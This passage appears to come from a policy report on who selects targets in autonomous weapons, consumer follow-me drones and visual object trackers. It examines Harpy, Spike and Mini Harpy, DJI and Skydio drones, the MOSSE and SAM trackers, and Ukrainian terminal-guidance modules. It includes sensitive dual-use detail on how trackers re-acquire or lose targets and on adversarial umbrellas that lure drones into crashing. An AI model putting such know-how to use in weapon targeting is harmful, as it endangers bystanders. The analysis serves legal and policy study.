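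Lawyers disagree about when anyone can complete verification for a weapon like Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must decide at activation whether every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari replies that there is no particular object to classify at activation, and that a weapon matching a signal to its library is already carrying out part of the verification. If people had to make every legal determination beforehand, he argues, nobody could lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw.

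Sari's account describes Harpy's flight better, because the people launching it may not know which radar it will hit. But the ICRC's approach has a practical advantage, because the area, duration and library are all set before launch, so someone can check them and refuse to launch if they are too broad.

The disagreement matters most for bystanders. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can weigh the two properly without knowing which radar the weapon will hit and what stands beside it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this after launch. The weapon can send what it has found to a person and wait for a decision, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which most experts consider beyond current systems. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects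 might be harmed, which would make it considerably less useful militarily.

Spike's video link already provides the information a person would need. Harpy apparently couldn't even break off near civilians without a different sensor, because IAI lists only an anti-radiation seeker, which can find a radar but can't detect a bus parked next to it.

### Two modes in one weapon

Manufacturers' labels don't reliably show whether a person or the weapon selects the target. EuroSpike writes that Spike in fire-and-forget mode "autonomously eliminates targets", although a gunner has chosen them. IAI also lists "Fire and Forget" among Harpy's highlights, but Harpy finds its own targets. Rafael calls the whole SPICE family autonomous, including bombs that attack a building a mission planner has chosen.

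According to the makers' documents, Spike has modes in which a person selects the target, while Harpy has only a search mode. SPICE-250 comes closer to having both, but the two options in Rafael's release concern how the bomb homes in on a target that the pilot has already allocated. Weiss told C4ISRNET that a person can abort or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. If nobody does, the bomb continues toward the target it matched itself.

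Rafael has since added target recognition to the Spike family. The L-Spike 4X, announced in October 2025, can reach a target area 40 km away in five minutes and circle there for up to 25 more, according to Breaking Defense's *Rafael unveils new high-speed L-Spike 4X loitering munition* (2025). While it circles, recognition software identifies possible targets and relays them to the operator, according to Army Technology. One operator can supervise four of the missiles "while retaining human decision authority", according to the company release published by ASDNews, *Rafael to Unveil L-SPIKE 4X Launched Effect at AUSA 2025* (2025).

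As described, the machine proposes a target for a person to confirm, so the missile resembles the systems that Gubrud calls "nearly autonomous". An inspector couldn't tell this from the launcher, because it also fires the ordinary Spike NLOS.

A smaller relative of Harpy is the clearest case of both modes in one product. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a 50 kg weapon with a camera and a radar-homing seeker. The brochure advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets, and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. On the product page, IAI lists man-in-the-loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option".

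IAI doesn't explain how the choice between the modes is made. It might depend on the seeker, with the weapon homing on radars by itself and an operator guiding it by camera to all other targets. An earlier IAI statement in Janes supports this, since it pairs radar homing with camera guidance by a person. In that statement, IAI also promises that operators have control up to the last moment, including the power to stop an attack. But the brochure describes an automatic search for targets "of all types", which suggests that the autonomous mode can use the camera too.

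"Option" could also mean a feature the buyer orders, a setting a planner enters before launch, or a switch the operator can use in flight. If the buyer orders it, some Mini Harpies may not have the search function at all, and an inspector might be able to confirm that. If a planner sets it, two identical weapons could be in different modes on the same day. If the operator can switch it in flight, they could choose the target at first and later let the weapon choose, long after any inspection.

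## Consumer drones that follow a chosen person or vehicle

Makers of camera drones explain more than IAI does about how their products' modes work, because their customers need instructions. Their manuals and release notes describe how the user chooses the person or vehicle to film, and how the method changed. In 2016 the user drew a box around the subject. By 2024 a small drone could take off from someone's palm and follow the person its camera found. Manufacturers presented each change as a convenience for people who wanted to film themselves.

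### Following a beacon, then a picture

Early follow-me drones could follow a person without recognising them. The Verge's *AirDog is back with a new drone optimized for extreme athletes* describes the AirDog its reporter first saw in 2015. The subject carried an "electronic leash" that sent their position to the drone and helped it predict where a fast-moving skateboarder would be next. The user chose the subject by handing someone the leash. If two skateboarders swapped leashes, the drone would film the wrong one, but similar jackets would not affect its tracking. The method only works with a subject who agrees to carry the device.

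The Phantom 4, from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, could follow a subject that carried no tracking device. The *Phantom 4 User Manual* (2016) describes the drone's tracking function, ActiveTrack. The user hovers the drone at least 3 metres above the ground, drags a box around an object on the phone's screen and taps the box to confirm. The box turns green when the drone is tracking, or red if the software has not identified the object, in which case the user has to try again.

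The person's choice of target is fully a designation, but the software can reject it, so the person can choose only what the tracker can follow. DJI also warned users not to select an area containing people or animals.

Beacon tracking continued for a time alongside camera tracking. The Mavic Pro, another DJI drone, had both ActiveTrack and a "Follow Me" mode based on satellite positioning, according to *DJI Mavic Pro*, a hobbyist's guide. An inspector who found a follow function on that drone would still have had to check whether it used camera images or satellite positions.

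### Three ways to choose

Drawing a box around a moving subject is slow. DJI's Mavic Pro manual (2016) told users to tap the subject and tap again to confirm, and to drag a box only if the drone had not recognised the subject automatically. DJI's *Spark User Manual* (2017) gives the same instructions for a smaller model. Once the drone recognises objects itself, the user can choose among them. On the Mini 4 Pro, the user can drag a box or switch on "Subject Scanning" in the control settings and tap a green icon, according to the British drone dealer heliguy.

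With both methods, a person makes the final choice and the drone follows one subject. A user who draws a box can try anything in the picture, including a kind of object the software has never recognised. Tapping an icon limits the user to the software's list, and the user may overlook a person or car that has no icon.

In the third way, subjects volunteer themselves by their position and gestures, without anyone marking them on a screen. DJI explains that in the Mavic Pro's Gesture Mode, the user taps an icon and then steps in front of the camera so that the drone can recognise them. The user raises both arms and waves to confirm the distance, and the drone takes a photograph after a countdown.

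With its R1 drone in 2018, the American company Skydio made automatic identification of the user part of ordinary filming. According to MIT News, the user places the R1 on the ground or holds it in a hand, then swipes up in the app. The drone lifts off, identifies the user and starts tracking. A person could also choose the target directly. When a reporter from The Verge tried the R1, Skydio's chief executive tapped the reporter's image on the live video, and the drone followed him through the trees.

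The DJI Neo, a small self-flying camera, removed the phone from this routine. In its manual, DJI (2024) tells the user to hold the drone on an open palm with the camera facing the subject and press a button. The drone must complete "subject confirmation" before takeoff, and the user can cancel during a countdown. It then flies and records by itself, and it follows only people. heliguy's *How user-friendly is DJI Neo 2's palm control?* describes the same arrangement on the drone's successor, the Neo 2, also for people only.

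The person holding the Neo aims its camera, usually at themselves, and if only one person is in view, the holder has in effect chosen the subject. Scharre and Horowitz's pilot, who fires when only one aircraft will be in the missile's acquisition basket, makes a similar kind of choice. If two people stand side by side in front of the Neo, a person has still aimed the camera, but the software has to choose which of them to follow or refuse to take off. DJI's instructions for palm take-off give no rule for that case.

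All three ways are available on a single Neo, so an inspector would need to know how the user had started a particular flight. A user flying the Neo with a controller can select a subject by hand or enable Subject Scanning, according to heliguy's guide to the model.

### Changes that came by update

Manufacturers delivered several of these changes to drones that people already owned. The Mavic 3 is the clearest example. DJI launched it in November 2021 with obstacle sensors facing in all directions but without any form of ActiveTrack (DC Rainmaker, 2021). In December, DroneXL (2021) reported that new firmware (the software stored in the drone itself) had added ActiveTrack 5.0, for use with an updated phone app. The update let existing drones follow a person without any new hardware.

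Another update, the Phantom 4's firmware version 1.0.0288, "added support for recognizing non-human subjects", according to DJI's *New Phantom 4 Firmware Is Here*. The wording implies that the drone could already recognise people, despite the warning in the manual.

On 30 May 2018, Skydio (2018) announced an update, available that day, that let its R1 drone follow cars and other vehicles. Engadget's *Skydio's R1 drone can autonomously follow your car, too* (2018) reports that the company had trained the drone's neural networks on large collections of car images and that users could film only on closed courses. The car function first had its own filming modes, but a later update made cars available as a subject in every mode. The update changed what the drone could follow, but users still chose the particular car by tagging it, as SlashGear's *The Skydio Self-Flying Drone Just Got A Huge Camera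 AI Upgrade* explains.

At least one firmware update changed how a drone's target could be chosen. DJI's *Phantom 4 Release Notes* (2017) lists Gesture among the flight modes added on 6 July 2017. If the mode worked as it did on the Mavic Pro, drones that followed a hand-drawn box when they were bought could now also pick out a person who stepped in front of them and waved. The Neo's palm take-off, by contrast, appears in the 2024 manual as a basic function of a new product. The records therefore show all three ways of choosing a target in consumer drones, but not one aircraft gaining all three through updates.

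A setting or another company's app can change who or what chooses the target without a software update. Subject Scanning on the Mini 4 Pro is one such setting. DJI's *Creating a TapFly and ActiveTrack Missions Application* (2020) introduces outside developers to ActiveTrack and to TapFly, a function that flies the drone towards a point in the picture. DJI writes that the coordinate for TapFly "can come from a user tap". This wording allows for other sources, so a record of the coordinate alone would not establish that a person had touched the screen.

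### Distance, speed and a lost subject

The published limits on distance and speed are modest. According to MIT News, the R1 stayed between 10 and 30 feet (about 3 to 9 metres) from its subject when it flew by itself. Under palm or phone control, the Neo can fly up to 50 metres away and 30 metres high. Its top speed in Follow Me mode is 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) in one edition of DJI's manual and 5.5 in another, possibly because the editions cover different firmware or national versions. Some limits are only software settings, and DJI (2017) raised the Mavic Pro's maximum speed in ActiveTrack to 15 metres per second in an update.

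DJI's warnings for the Phantom 4 are close to a list of what makes image tracking difficult:

- the subject changes shape drastically as it moves
- something may hide it for a long time
- its colour or pattern resembles the background
- it is moving over snow
- the light is very dim or very bright.

The tracking gates of Walleye and Maverick had trouble with some of the same conditions, decades earlier and with much simpler electronics.

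DJI's follow drones have changed more in how they respond to losing a subject than in speed or range. If the Phantom 4 or the Spark lost its subject because it was moving too fast or something blocked the view, DJI told the user to select it again, so the resumed tracking depended on a second human designation. When the Neo loses the person, it hovers, and DJI instructs the subject to return to the camera's view for "successful subject confirmation". The user doesn't have to mark anyone, so the drone judges whom to resume following. DJI doesn't explain in that passage how the drone distinguishes the returning person from a stranger who enters the view first.

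This is the same re-acquisition problem as in the example of the two lorries on the road, and here the drone routinely makes the judgement itself. A mistake by the Neo spoils a video. A camera drone can also wait safely by hovering, which a missile in its last few seconds can't do.

Reviewers have mostly tested whether these drones keep up and avoid trees. The Verge's reporter ran around trying to make Skydio's R1 hit trunks and branches, and the company's chief executive told him that the drone used details such as his blue jacket to keep track of him. Those details should help in a wood, but presumably less in a group of people wearing the same jacket.

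In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested the security of such systems more severely. They explain that, besides the tracker, a typical tracking drone has a controller that turns and moves the drone to keep the tracker's box centred in the picture and at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the controller treats the subject as further away and moves the drone closer.

The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, made umbrellas with printed patterns that caused the tracker to draw too small a box around its target. They first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, with a tracker whose workings they knew. Every time, they lured it close enough to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They also tried the method on three commercial drones, DJI's Mini 4 Pro and Neo and the HoverAir X1, without access to the software. In demonstrations, these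 drones came close and were captured or crashed.

When the drones failed, the box they were following had stopped matching the person, although the user had chosen the right person and the drones had not switched to somebody else. As with the Maverick that flew over a tank, the software had registered no loss, so a rule that a drone must hover after losing its target would not have helped. Xie and colleagues set out to shorten the distance between drone and subject, so their results don't establish how often a consumer drone switches from one person to another when two people cross.

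### What connects these drones to weapons

The strongest documented link to weapons is through the makers of the AirDog, Agris Kipurs and Ilya Nevdahs, who founded Origin Robotics in Latvia in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kipurs told AIN (2024) that they had seen a chance to use their decade of building drones for action sports to create an alternative to expensive precision-guided munitions. The company's first product, BEAK, is a drone for intelligence gathering and precision strikes that one person can carry. AIN describes it as battlefield-tested.

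Origin also makes BLAZE, an explosive interceptor for use against other drones. The Latvian investment agency, LIAA, reports deliveries to Estonia, Latvia and Belgium, and later announced that France had chosen BLAZE after tests of several interceptors. The founders and their experience are therefore a documented link between a consumer follow-me drone and weapons in service.

Kipurs's mention of experience does not show that AirDog's tracking software was reused in BLAZE. AirDog found its subject through a leash the subject carried. An enemy drone will not carry one, and BLAZE uses radar and a camera instead. Kipurs may have meant experience with flight control, manufacturing or something else a company learns from selling drones.

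Operating BLAZE does resemble using the consumer products. According to Janes, Kipurs said at one demonstration that artificial intelligence offers the operator a choice of targets to intercept, which is similar to tapping one of several icons under Subject Scanning. Reardon (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, reports that the interceptor can detect a target, take off and acquire it autonomously, with a final visual confirmation by a person. A Neo user can instead stop the flight by pressing a button during the countdown. If the person does nothing, however, the Neo takes off, whereas a weapon that requires confirmation should not attack.

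Such likenesses are weak evidence of a common origin, because any designer who pairs a detector with a touchscreen is likely to end up with boxes that people tap. A shared chip is even weaker evidence. IEEE Spectrum reports that the R1 ran on Nvidia's TX1, a general-purpose processor that can run many kinds of image software. Finding the same chip in a weapon would show that the weapon could run a tracker or a detector, but not where its code came from.

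DJI's manuals and release notes contain no sign that ActiveTrack's code went into a military tracking module, though a manufacturer would have little reason to mention it there. Xie and colleagues warn that people could misuse tracking drones by fitting them with explosives. That would turn the whole drone into a weapon, which is different from a military supplier reusing its software. Establishing reuse would take a licence, an engineer's admission or a comparison of the code.

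## Starting the same tracker from a click or from a detector

Comparing the code of two trackers could show whether one came from the other, but it would show less about who chooses the target. A tracker needs only a seed to start, which can come from a person's tap or from a detector, and most of its code can stay the same either way.

### What a tracker does with its seed

Most trackers start by building a description of whatever is inside the seed. In each new frame, they score places against that description and move to the best match. They then update the description or, if even the best match is poor, report that they have lost the object.

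*Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) introduced a simple early tracker called MOSSE. It describes the object with a correlation filter, which is a grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the software multiplies the weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the products to get a score.

The seed is a small window around the object in the first frame. The software makes eight slightly distorted copies of this window, then calculates the filter whose output across all eight is closest to a single sharp peak at the object's centre. In the next frame, it applies the filter to the area around the object's last position, and the highest output gives the new position. The Fourier transform speeds up the calculations enough that MOSSE could process 669 frames a second on a desktop computer of the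 time.

After each frame, the software updates the filter, giving the new frame a weight of 0.125 and everything before it a weight of 0.875. This lets the filter adapt when a face turns or a car drives into shade. But after 30 updates, or one second of ordinary video, the first frame's weight has fallen to 0.875³⁰, or less than 2 per cent. By then, the filter is based almost entirely on what the tracker itself has found since the person marked the object.

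To detect a loss, Bolme and colleagues measure how far the peak stands out from the rest of the scores, leaving out a small square around the peak:

*peak-to-sidelobe ratio = (highest score − average of the other scores) ÷ standard deviation of the other scores*

If the other scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a peak of 0.95 gives a ratio of 31 and a peak of 0.23 gives a ratio of 7. In the researchers' experience, the ratio lies between 20 and 60 in normal tracking, and a drop to around 7 indicates that the object is hidden or that tracking has failed. The tracker can then stop updating its filter and resume if a similar-looking object reappears.

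In seven test videos of cars, toys and faces, the ratio was always low when the tracker drifted or failed. In one video, the tracker slid from the centre of a man's face to his eye as he turned his head. But seven videos is a small test, and the ratio measures only how sharply one place stands out, so a second object that looks the same can score just as high.

Six years later, Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues replaced the hand-designed filter with a neural network in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (2016). They trained it on pairs of frames from more than 4,400 videos to give a high score when two image patches show the same object and a low score when they don't. They ignored the object's class during training, so the network learned to compare objects without classifying them. It is called "Siamese" because it puts both patches through the same calculation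 before comparing them.

This tracker uses the patch from the first frame as its description of the object and never updates it, so the initial selection determines what it looks for in every later frame. In each new frame, it searches an area about four times the object's previous size, lowers the scores of places far from the last position, and picks the place with the highest score. The published procedure has no step for declaring the object lost, so if the object leaves the picture, the tracker still moves to whatever scores best.

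Most newer trackers store several past views of the object. *SAM 2* (2024) extended Meta's Segment Anything Model from single pictures to video by adding such a memory. The user marks an object with a point, a box or a mask that covers its pixels. *Video Object Segmentation via SAM 2* (2024), by entrants in a tracking competition, explains that the model outlines the object in each new frame by comparing that frame with its memories of the marked frame and of its own earlier predictions. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) states that this memory holds seven frames: the marked one, which stays permanently, and the six most recent.

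### One line of code

Suppose someone films a beach with a phone, and a detector scores four objects in the picture for how well they fit the class "dog":

- dog A: 0.81
- dog B: 0.78
- dog C, half hidden behind a windbreak: 0.40
- a brown bag: 0.22

The person filming owns dog B and taps it. In another version of the app, nobody taps, and the software starts with the highest score, so it follows dog A. In generic pseudocode, the two versions look like this:

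```
boxes = detect(first_frame)

# version 1: a person chooses
seed = box_under(tap, boxes)

# version 2: the software chooses
seed = box_with_highest_score(boxes)

# the rest is the same in both versions
description = describe(first_frame, seed)
for frame in later_frames:
    place, match = best_match(frame, description)
    if match < limit:
        report("lost")
    else:
        description = update(description, frame, place)
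```

The tracker starts at the line with `describe`, which takes a frame and a box. The box is just four numbers, so the tracker has no way to distinguish a box set by a person's click from one chosen by a detector's score. In this code, a rule about who selects the target therefore applies only to the line that sets the seed.

Now suppose that a cloud passes and dog A's score drops from 0.81 to 0.77. That change of 0.04 makes version 2 start with dog B instead, although the dogs and the owner's wishes are the same. In version 1, the tap still lands on dog B. Both versions now happen to follow the same dog, and somebody who watched only the finished video could not tell which version had made it.

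The scores don't measure which dog anybody wants to film, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.78 may come only from the light or each dog's pose. Instead of picking the dog with the highest score, a developer could have the software pick the largest dog or the one nearest the middle of the picture. Picking the one nearest the middle gives the person some influence again, since they aim the camera, as the holder of a palm-launched drone does.

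Counting lines of code arguably understates the difference. Version 1 needs a person who is watching at the right moment, a screen that shows them enough to choose, and time to tap. That person also has reasons for their choice, which the detector doesn't. But these differences all lie outside the tracker. Version 1 also uses the detector, to draw the boxes that the owner can tap, so the detector doesn't distinguish the two versions either. However, the owner could tap dog C, whereas version 2 would never start with it while dog A or B was in view.

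### "This dog" and "every dog"

Meta's next model, SAM 3, offers both ways of choosing what to follow (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A visual prompt is a point, box or mask, and the model follows the one object it marks. A concept prompt is a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example of the object in a picture, or both. The model finds and follows every object that matches.

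In the beach example, a tap on dog B returns dog B, while the word "dog" returns dogs A and B, and perhaps dog C, depending on the cut-off. The bag should score too low to be included, unless the cut-off is set low enough.

In SAM 3, a box can designate a particular object or describe a type of object. If the owner draws a box around dog B as a visual prompt, the model follows dog B. If the owner draws the same box as a positive example, the model looks for all the dogs. The box is the same four numbers in both cases, so a record of it without the mode wouldn't show whether the owner had designated one dog or described a type.

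With a concept prompt, SAM 3 runs a detector on every frame alongside its tracker. The tracker follows the known objects from frame to frame, and the software matches its outlines with the detector's by how much they overlap. If a detected object matches none of the tracked ones, the software starts a new track for it. So if the prompt is "dog" and a fourth dog runs onto the beach, SAM 3 begins to follow it without another prompt, whereas the tap limited tracking to one object.

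The software delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second of ordinary video, to avoid following false detections. It drops a new track unless the detector confirms it in at least half of those frames. The delay and the confirmation rule are settings that also affect which objects end up in the group.

The same tracker serves both modes. Carion and colleagues write that its memory draws on past frames and on the frames where the object was "first detected or user-prompted". So a detection can take the same place in memory as a person's tap, as in the pseudocode.

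A phrase can also be narrow enough to fit only one object. Meta says SAM 3 can tell apart similar phrases such as "a player in white" and "a player in red". If only one player on the pitch wears red, the second phrase picks out that player almost as a tap would. If another player in red comes on, the model follows both without a new prompt, so the number of targets depends on who is in the picture.

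People also disagree about what a phrase includes. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, and people may differ over whether "mirror" includes the frame. SAM 3 scored 54.1 for outlining the objects that fit a phrase, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people, on the part of Meta's picture benchmark that three people labelled independently. On video, it reached more than 80 per cent of the human score. In practice, "all the dogs" means all the objects that SAM 3 classifies as dogs, and that set may leave out a real dog or include something else.

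A tap can also be ambiguous, since someone who taps a bicycle tyre may want the tyre or the whole bicycle. SAM 3 produces several outlines and, unless the person taps again, keeps the one with the highest confidence. On 37 image datasets, its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by 66.1 per cent on average after one click and 81.3 per cent after three. So a person may choose a place in the image while the software determines which object to outline there. This hardly matters for a dog on sand, but it might if the dog were lying against another dog.

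The source of the seed doesn't always show who selected the target. An app could use the word "dog" to start a track on every dog, then let the owner tap the one to keep in the middle of the picture. The detector would have supplied every seed, but the owner would still have chosen the target. Tracking every object before one is chosen now takes less computation. SAM 3.1, released by Meta in March 2026, follows many objects together, and Meta claims that it runs about seven times faster with 128 objects on one high-end processor. A rule that required a person to supply the seed would forbid the dog app, but permit one in which the owner draws a box that the software uses as an example of a type of object to track.

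### Where benchmarks get their seeds

Tests of trackers mostly leave out the choice of target. In the task that Bertinetto and colleagues describe, the object is "identified solely by a rectangle in the first frame". Somebody drew that rectangle when labelling the video, and the test program reads it from a file and passes it to the tracker. *LSVOS 2025 Challenge Report* (2025) describes one competition's task as following "user-selected" objects, but the tracker would work the same way with an outline from any other source.

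*Perception Test 2026* (Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Google DeepMind helped to organise. Entrants received videos with questions and had to track the objects that answered them. People wrote the questions, but in the winning entry a language model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, identified the objects, chose frames in which to mark them and supplied the boxes that seeded the tracker. The tracker, SAM 3, then followed the objects forwards and backwards from those frames.

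The runner-up divided the work more like "select, then track". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified the objects and drew boxes for the whole video. A later stage, which included SAM 2.1, could adjust the position of the boxes but not change which objects they belonged to. Designers can therefore build this division into a program by limiting what one part can change, although in this entry software handled both stages.

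The winning entry scored 0.664 on a measure from 0 to 1 that combines finding the right objects with keeping their identities apart, up from 0.497 for the best entry of 2025. The task is harder than following a box from a file because a system that misreads the question starts the tracker on the wrong object, and even a perfect tracker would then follow it.

Benchmarks that supply the initial target measure how well trackers follow an object after a person or software has chosen it. Models from the SAM family now dominate these benchmarks. Kristan, Matas and colleagues (2025), in *Visual object tracking and segmentation challenge workshop*, noted the rise of video segmentation models, which outline objects instead of drawing boxes around them. Čížek and colleagues reported that 92 per cent of the entries in the 2026 edition of the same challenge, VOTS, derived from the SAM family.

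Their own tracker, SAM3RL, keeps SAM 3 as it is but changes how it manages its memory. SAM 3 stores recent frames in which it is confident that the object is present. SAM3RL adds a small network that decides which stored frame to discard. The researchers trained it by rewarding it when the tracker's outlines agreed with the correct answers, including when the tracker correctly reported that the object was absent. These are the scores they report, out of 100:

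| Benchmark | What makes it difficult | SAM 3 | SAM3RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaSOT | Long videos | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| VOTS2026 | Look-alikes, hidden objects, objects that leave and return | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| VOT-LT2022 | Long absences | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| DiDi | Look-alikes | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| MOSEv2 | Crowds, small objects, frequent disappearances | 59.8 | 60.9 |

The rows use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row. A remote server scored the VOTS results, which makes accidental tuning harder. The comparison covers only trackers built on SAM, and Čížek and colleagues adapted the rival methods to SAM 3 themselves. *An Efficient Token Compression Framework for Visual Object Tracking* (2026) had already claimed a best result on LaSOT in May for a tracker with a different design.

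None of these numbers measures how likely a tracker is to stay on the right object. LaSOT's main score is based on the overlap between the tracker's box and the correct one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A tracker could average 78 per cent by drawing a slightly loose box around the right dog throughout, or by drawing a perfect box for 78 per cent of the video and following another dog for the rest. The average doesn't distinguish between these failures, which are very different for someone writing a rule about targets.

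According to *UTPTrack* (2026), the GOT-10k benchmark tests trackers only on kinds of object that don't occur in its training videos. In *Continuous Token-Level Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Visual Object Tracking* (2026), the tracker TLCTrack reaches an average overlap of 77.5 per cent on this benchmark. This is good evidence that modern trackers can follow objects they haven't been trained to recognise, as long as something else supplies the first box. A version of the beach app in which the owner draws the box wouldn't need to be able to recognise dogs.

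The seeds in these tests are better than many that a tracker would receive in use. People who label test data can take their time over a box, whereas a hurried tap or a detector's box may include part of a neighbouring object, so the scores probably overstate how well a tracker would perform from either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt*, that SAM 3, which they call the best current method, does worse on tiny objects.

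### Finding a lost object again

The difference between a tap and a detector's choice is clearest in the first frame. It can become smaller when the tracker loses the object and has to find it again. Suppose the owner has tapped dog B, and dog A is its brother with the same brown coat. Both run behind a beach hut. A typical tracker then goes through these steps:

1. **Detecting the loss.** The best match in the frame drops below a limit. MOSSE uses the peak ratio for this, while SAM 2 and SAM 3 estimate how likely it is that the object is visible.
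2. **Keeping the old description.** The tracker stops updating, because otherwise it would add pictures of the hut to its description of the dog.
3. **Searching.** It looks for the dog near the last position, in an area that may widen with time, or across the whole picture.
4. **Scoring the candidates.** It compares everything plausible in that area with the stored description.
5. **Accepting a match.** If the best candidate scores above a limit, the tracker treats it as the lost dog.
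6. **Updating again.** It adds the accepted dog to its description and carries on.

Suppose the limit is 0.60 and both dogs come out together. Dog A scores 0.74 because it is facing the way dog B was before. Dog B has turned round and scores 0.71. The tracker follows dog A because its score is higher, even though the owner chose dog B.

The software makes a choice at steps 4 and 5, where it compares several candidates and takes the best. Version 2 of the beach app did the same in the first frame, except that it compared the dogs with the class "dog", while the tracker compares them with a stored view of dog B. Ordinary tracking also picks the best of many places in each frame, but there the dog's last position is a strong guide, because a dog can't move far in a thirtieth of a second. The longer the dog stays behind the hut, the less its last position helps, so the tracker then depends mostly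 on how the dogs look.

This is arguably still tracking, because the owner chose dog B, the software is searching for dog B, and following dog A is a mistake about identity. That seems right if the other dog is a white poodle, because the stored description then fits only one candidate. If the dogs are two brown brothers, the description fits both. It has in effect become a description of a type, and small details such as which way a dog is facing determine which one the software follows. Re-acquisition therefore seems closer to selection the less the description distinguishes the candidates, and two dogs can be as hard to tell apart for a very good tracker as for a poor one.

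Step 6 can make the mistake permanent. Once MOSSE accepts dog A, its running average replaces dog B's appearance with dog A's at the usual rate. A tracker like SAM3RL always keeps the frame that the owner marked, so it has some chance of returning to dog B if both dogs are visible and look different enough. While an object is missing, SAM3RL also keeps both older views from before the disappearance and frames from the absence, whereas SAM 3 keeps the last views before the disappearance and the newest frame. This difference may help explain SAM3RL's gain of 5.5 points on VOT-LT2022, where trackers must find objects again after long absences.

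Improving how trackers handle look-alikes has been harder. DAM4SAM, an earlier memory rule designed for this problem, clearly helped SAM 2 on the DiDi benchmark, but most of that advantage disappeared on SAM 3. The seven trackers that Čížek and colleagues compared there, including their own, all scored between 70.8 and 72.0.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *VPTracker* that most trackers that combine pictures with language search only locally, and tend to fail when the object moves quickly or something hides it. Their tracker searches the whole picture, which they report reduces drift but introduces more distracting objects. On the beach, a local search might never find dog B if it came out at the far end of the hut. A search of the whole picture would reach dog B, but it would also take in every other brown dog in view.

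SAM 3 has another remedy, which uses the detector again. With a concept prompt, it checks every sixteenth frame for a detection that overlaps with the tracked object by at least 80 per cent. If the detection and the track both score above 0.8, it restarts the tracker from the detector's outline. At 30 frames a second, this can happen nearly twice a second. Carion and colleagues found that these restarts improved results, including after something had hidden an object. However, they designed the detector not to distinguish individuals. If the tracker has already switched from dog B to dog A, a clear view of dog A meets all the conditions, and the restart would probably reinforce the mistake. Software would then have supplied the latest seed, even if the owner had originally tapped the right dog.

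A designer can limit what the software decides in such cases, for example by requiring the best match to have a clear lead over the next. If that lead had to be at least 0.10, scores of 0.74 and 0.71 would be too close, and the tracker would keep reporting a loss. This doesn't help if dog A comes out alone, because there is no second match to compare it with. A higher minimum score would reject dog A more often, but it would also reject dog B whenever it had turned round or got wet.

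The tracker can also stop and prompt the owner to tap the target again, as DJI's Phantom 4 did. This returns the choice to a person, provided the tracker has detected that it lost the target and somebody is still watching the screen.

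## Terminal guidance modules on Ukrainian drones

Pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine often lose the video feed in the last seconds of a flight. Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can break the radio link, and so can a hill or building between the pilot and a low-flying drone. Ukrainian companies therefore sell small modules, each with a computer running tracking software and often a camera, that keep the drone heading for an object the pilot has marked. They call the function terminal guidance, last-mile targeting or target lock.

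Videos said to show such strikes circulated in early 2024. The defence news site TWZ, in *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, found the claims about them overblown because two different functions could explain the footage. An autopilot can hold the drone's last course after the link breaks, which may be enough to hit a parked tank. Tracking software can lock onto the tank and follow it if it drives off. A video of a strike on a parked vehicle therefore doesn't prove that the drone carried a tracker.

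### What the pilot does

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drone makers named the VGI-9 as one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission to enable the lock function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. Near the target area, the pilot searches the video, identifies a target by eye and activates the lock. The drone then flies to the selected point by itself, though the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

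The Fourth Law, a company founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, showed CSIS a similar hand-over with the module it sells as the TFL-1. The pilot finds a moving lorry in the enlarged part of the picture and flips one switch, which puts a red square around the lorry and gives the software control of the steering. One algorithm follows the lorry, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the lorry's outline. Flipping the switch, like tapping dog B in the beach app, is the person's designation and gives the tracker its seed.

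TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, announced its Last Mile module on 13 June 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the company said that automatic homing takes control when communication is lost and guides the drone to the strike "Alone. Without you." The hand-over may therefore be triggered by a failed link rather than by the pilot's decision. Presumably the pilot has to mark an object first, but the company's announcement, as reported, doesn't specify this. TAF also advertises the ability to abort a mission in flight, but once the link is lost, only the software could do so.

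The LITAVR is an interceptor that Ukrainian forces use against Russian Shahed-type attack drones. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* explains that the operator sees a highlighted target, confirms it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept". The interceptor then flies towards the target by itself, but the operator can still control its thrust and detonate it. The operator has more to do than with the other modules. However, the attack can still go ahead if the operator does nothing after pressing the button, because the LITAVR can also explode on contact.

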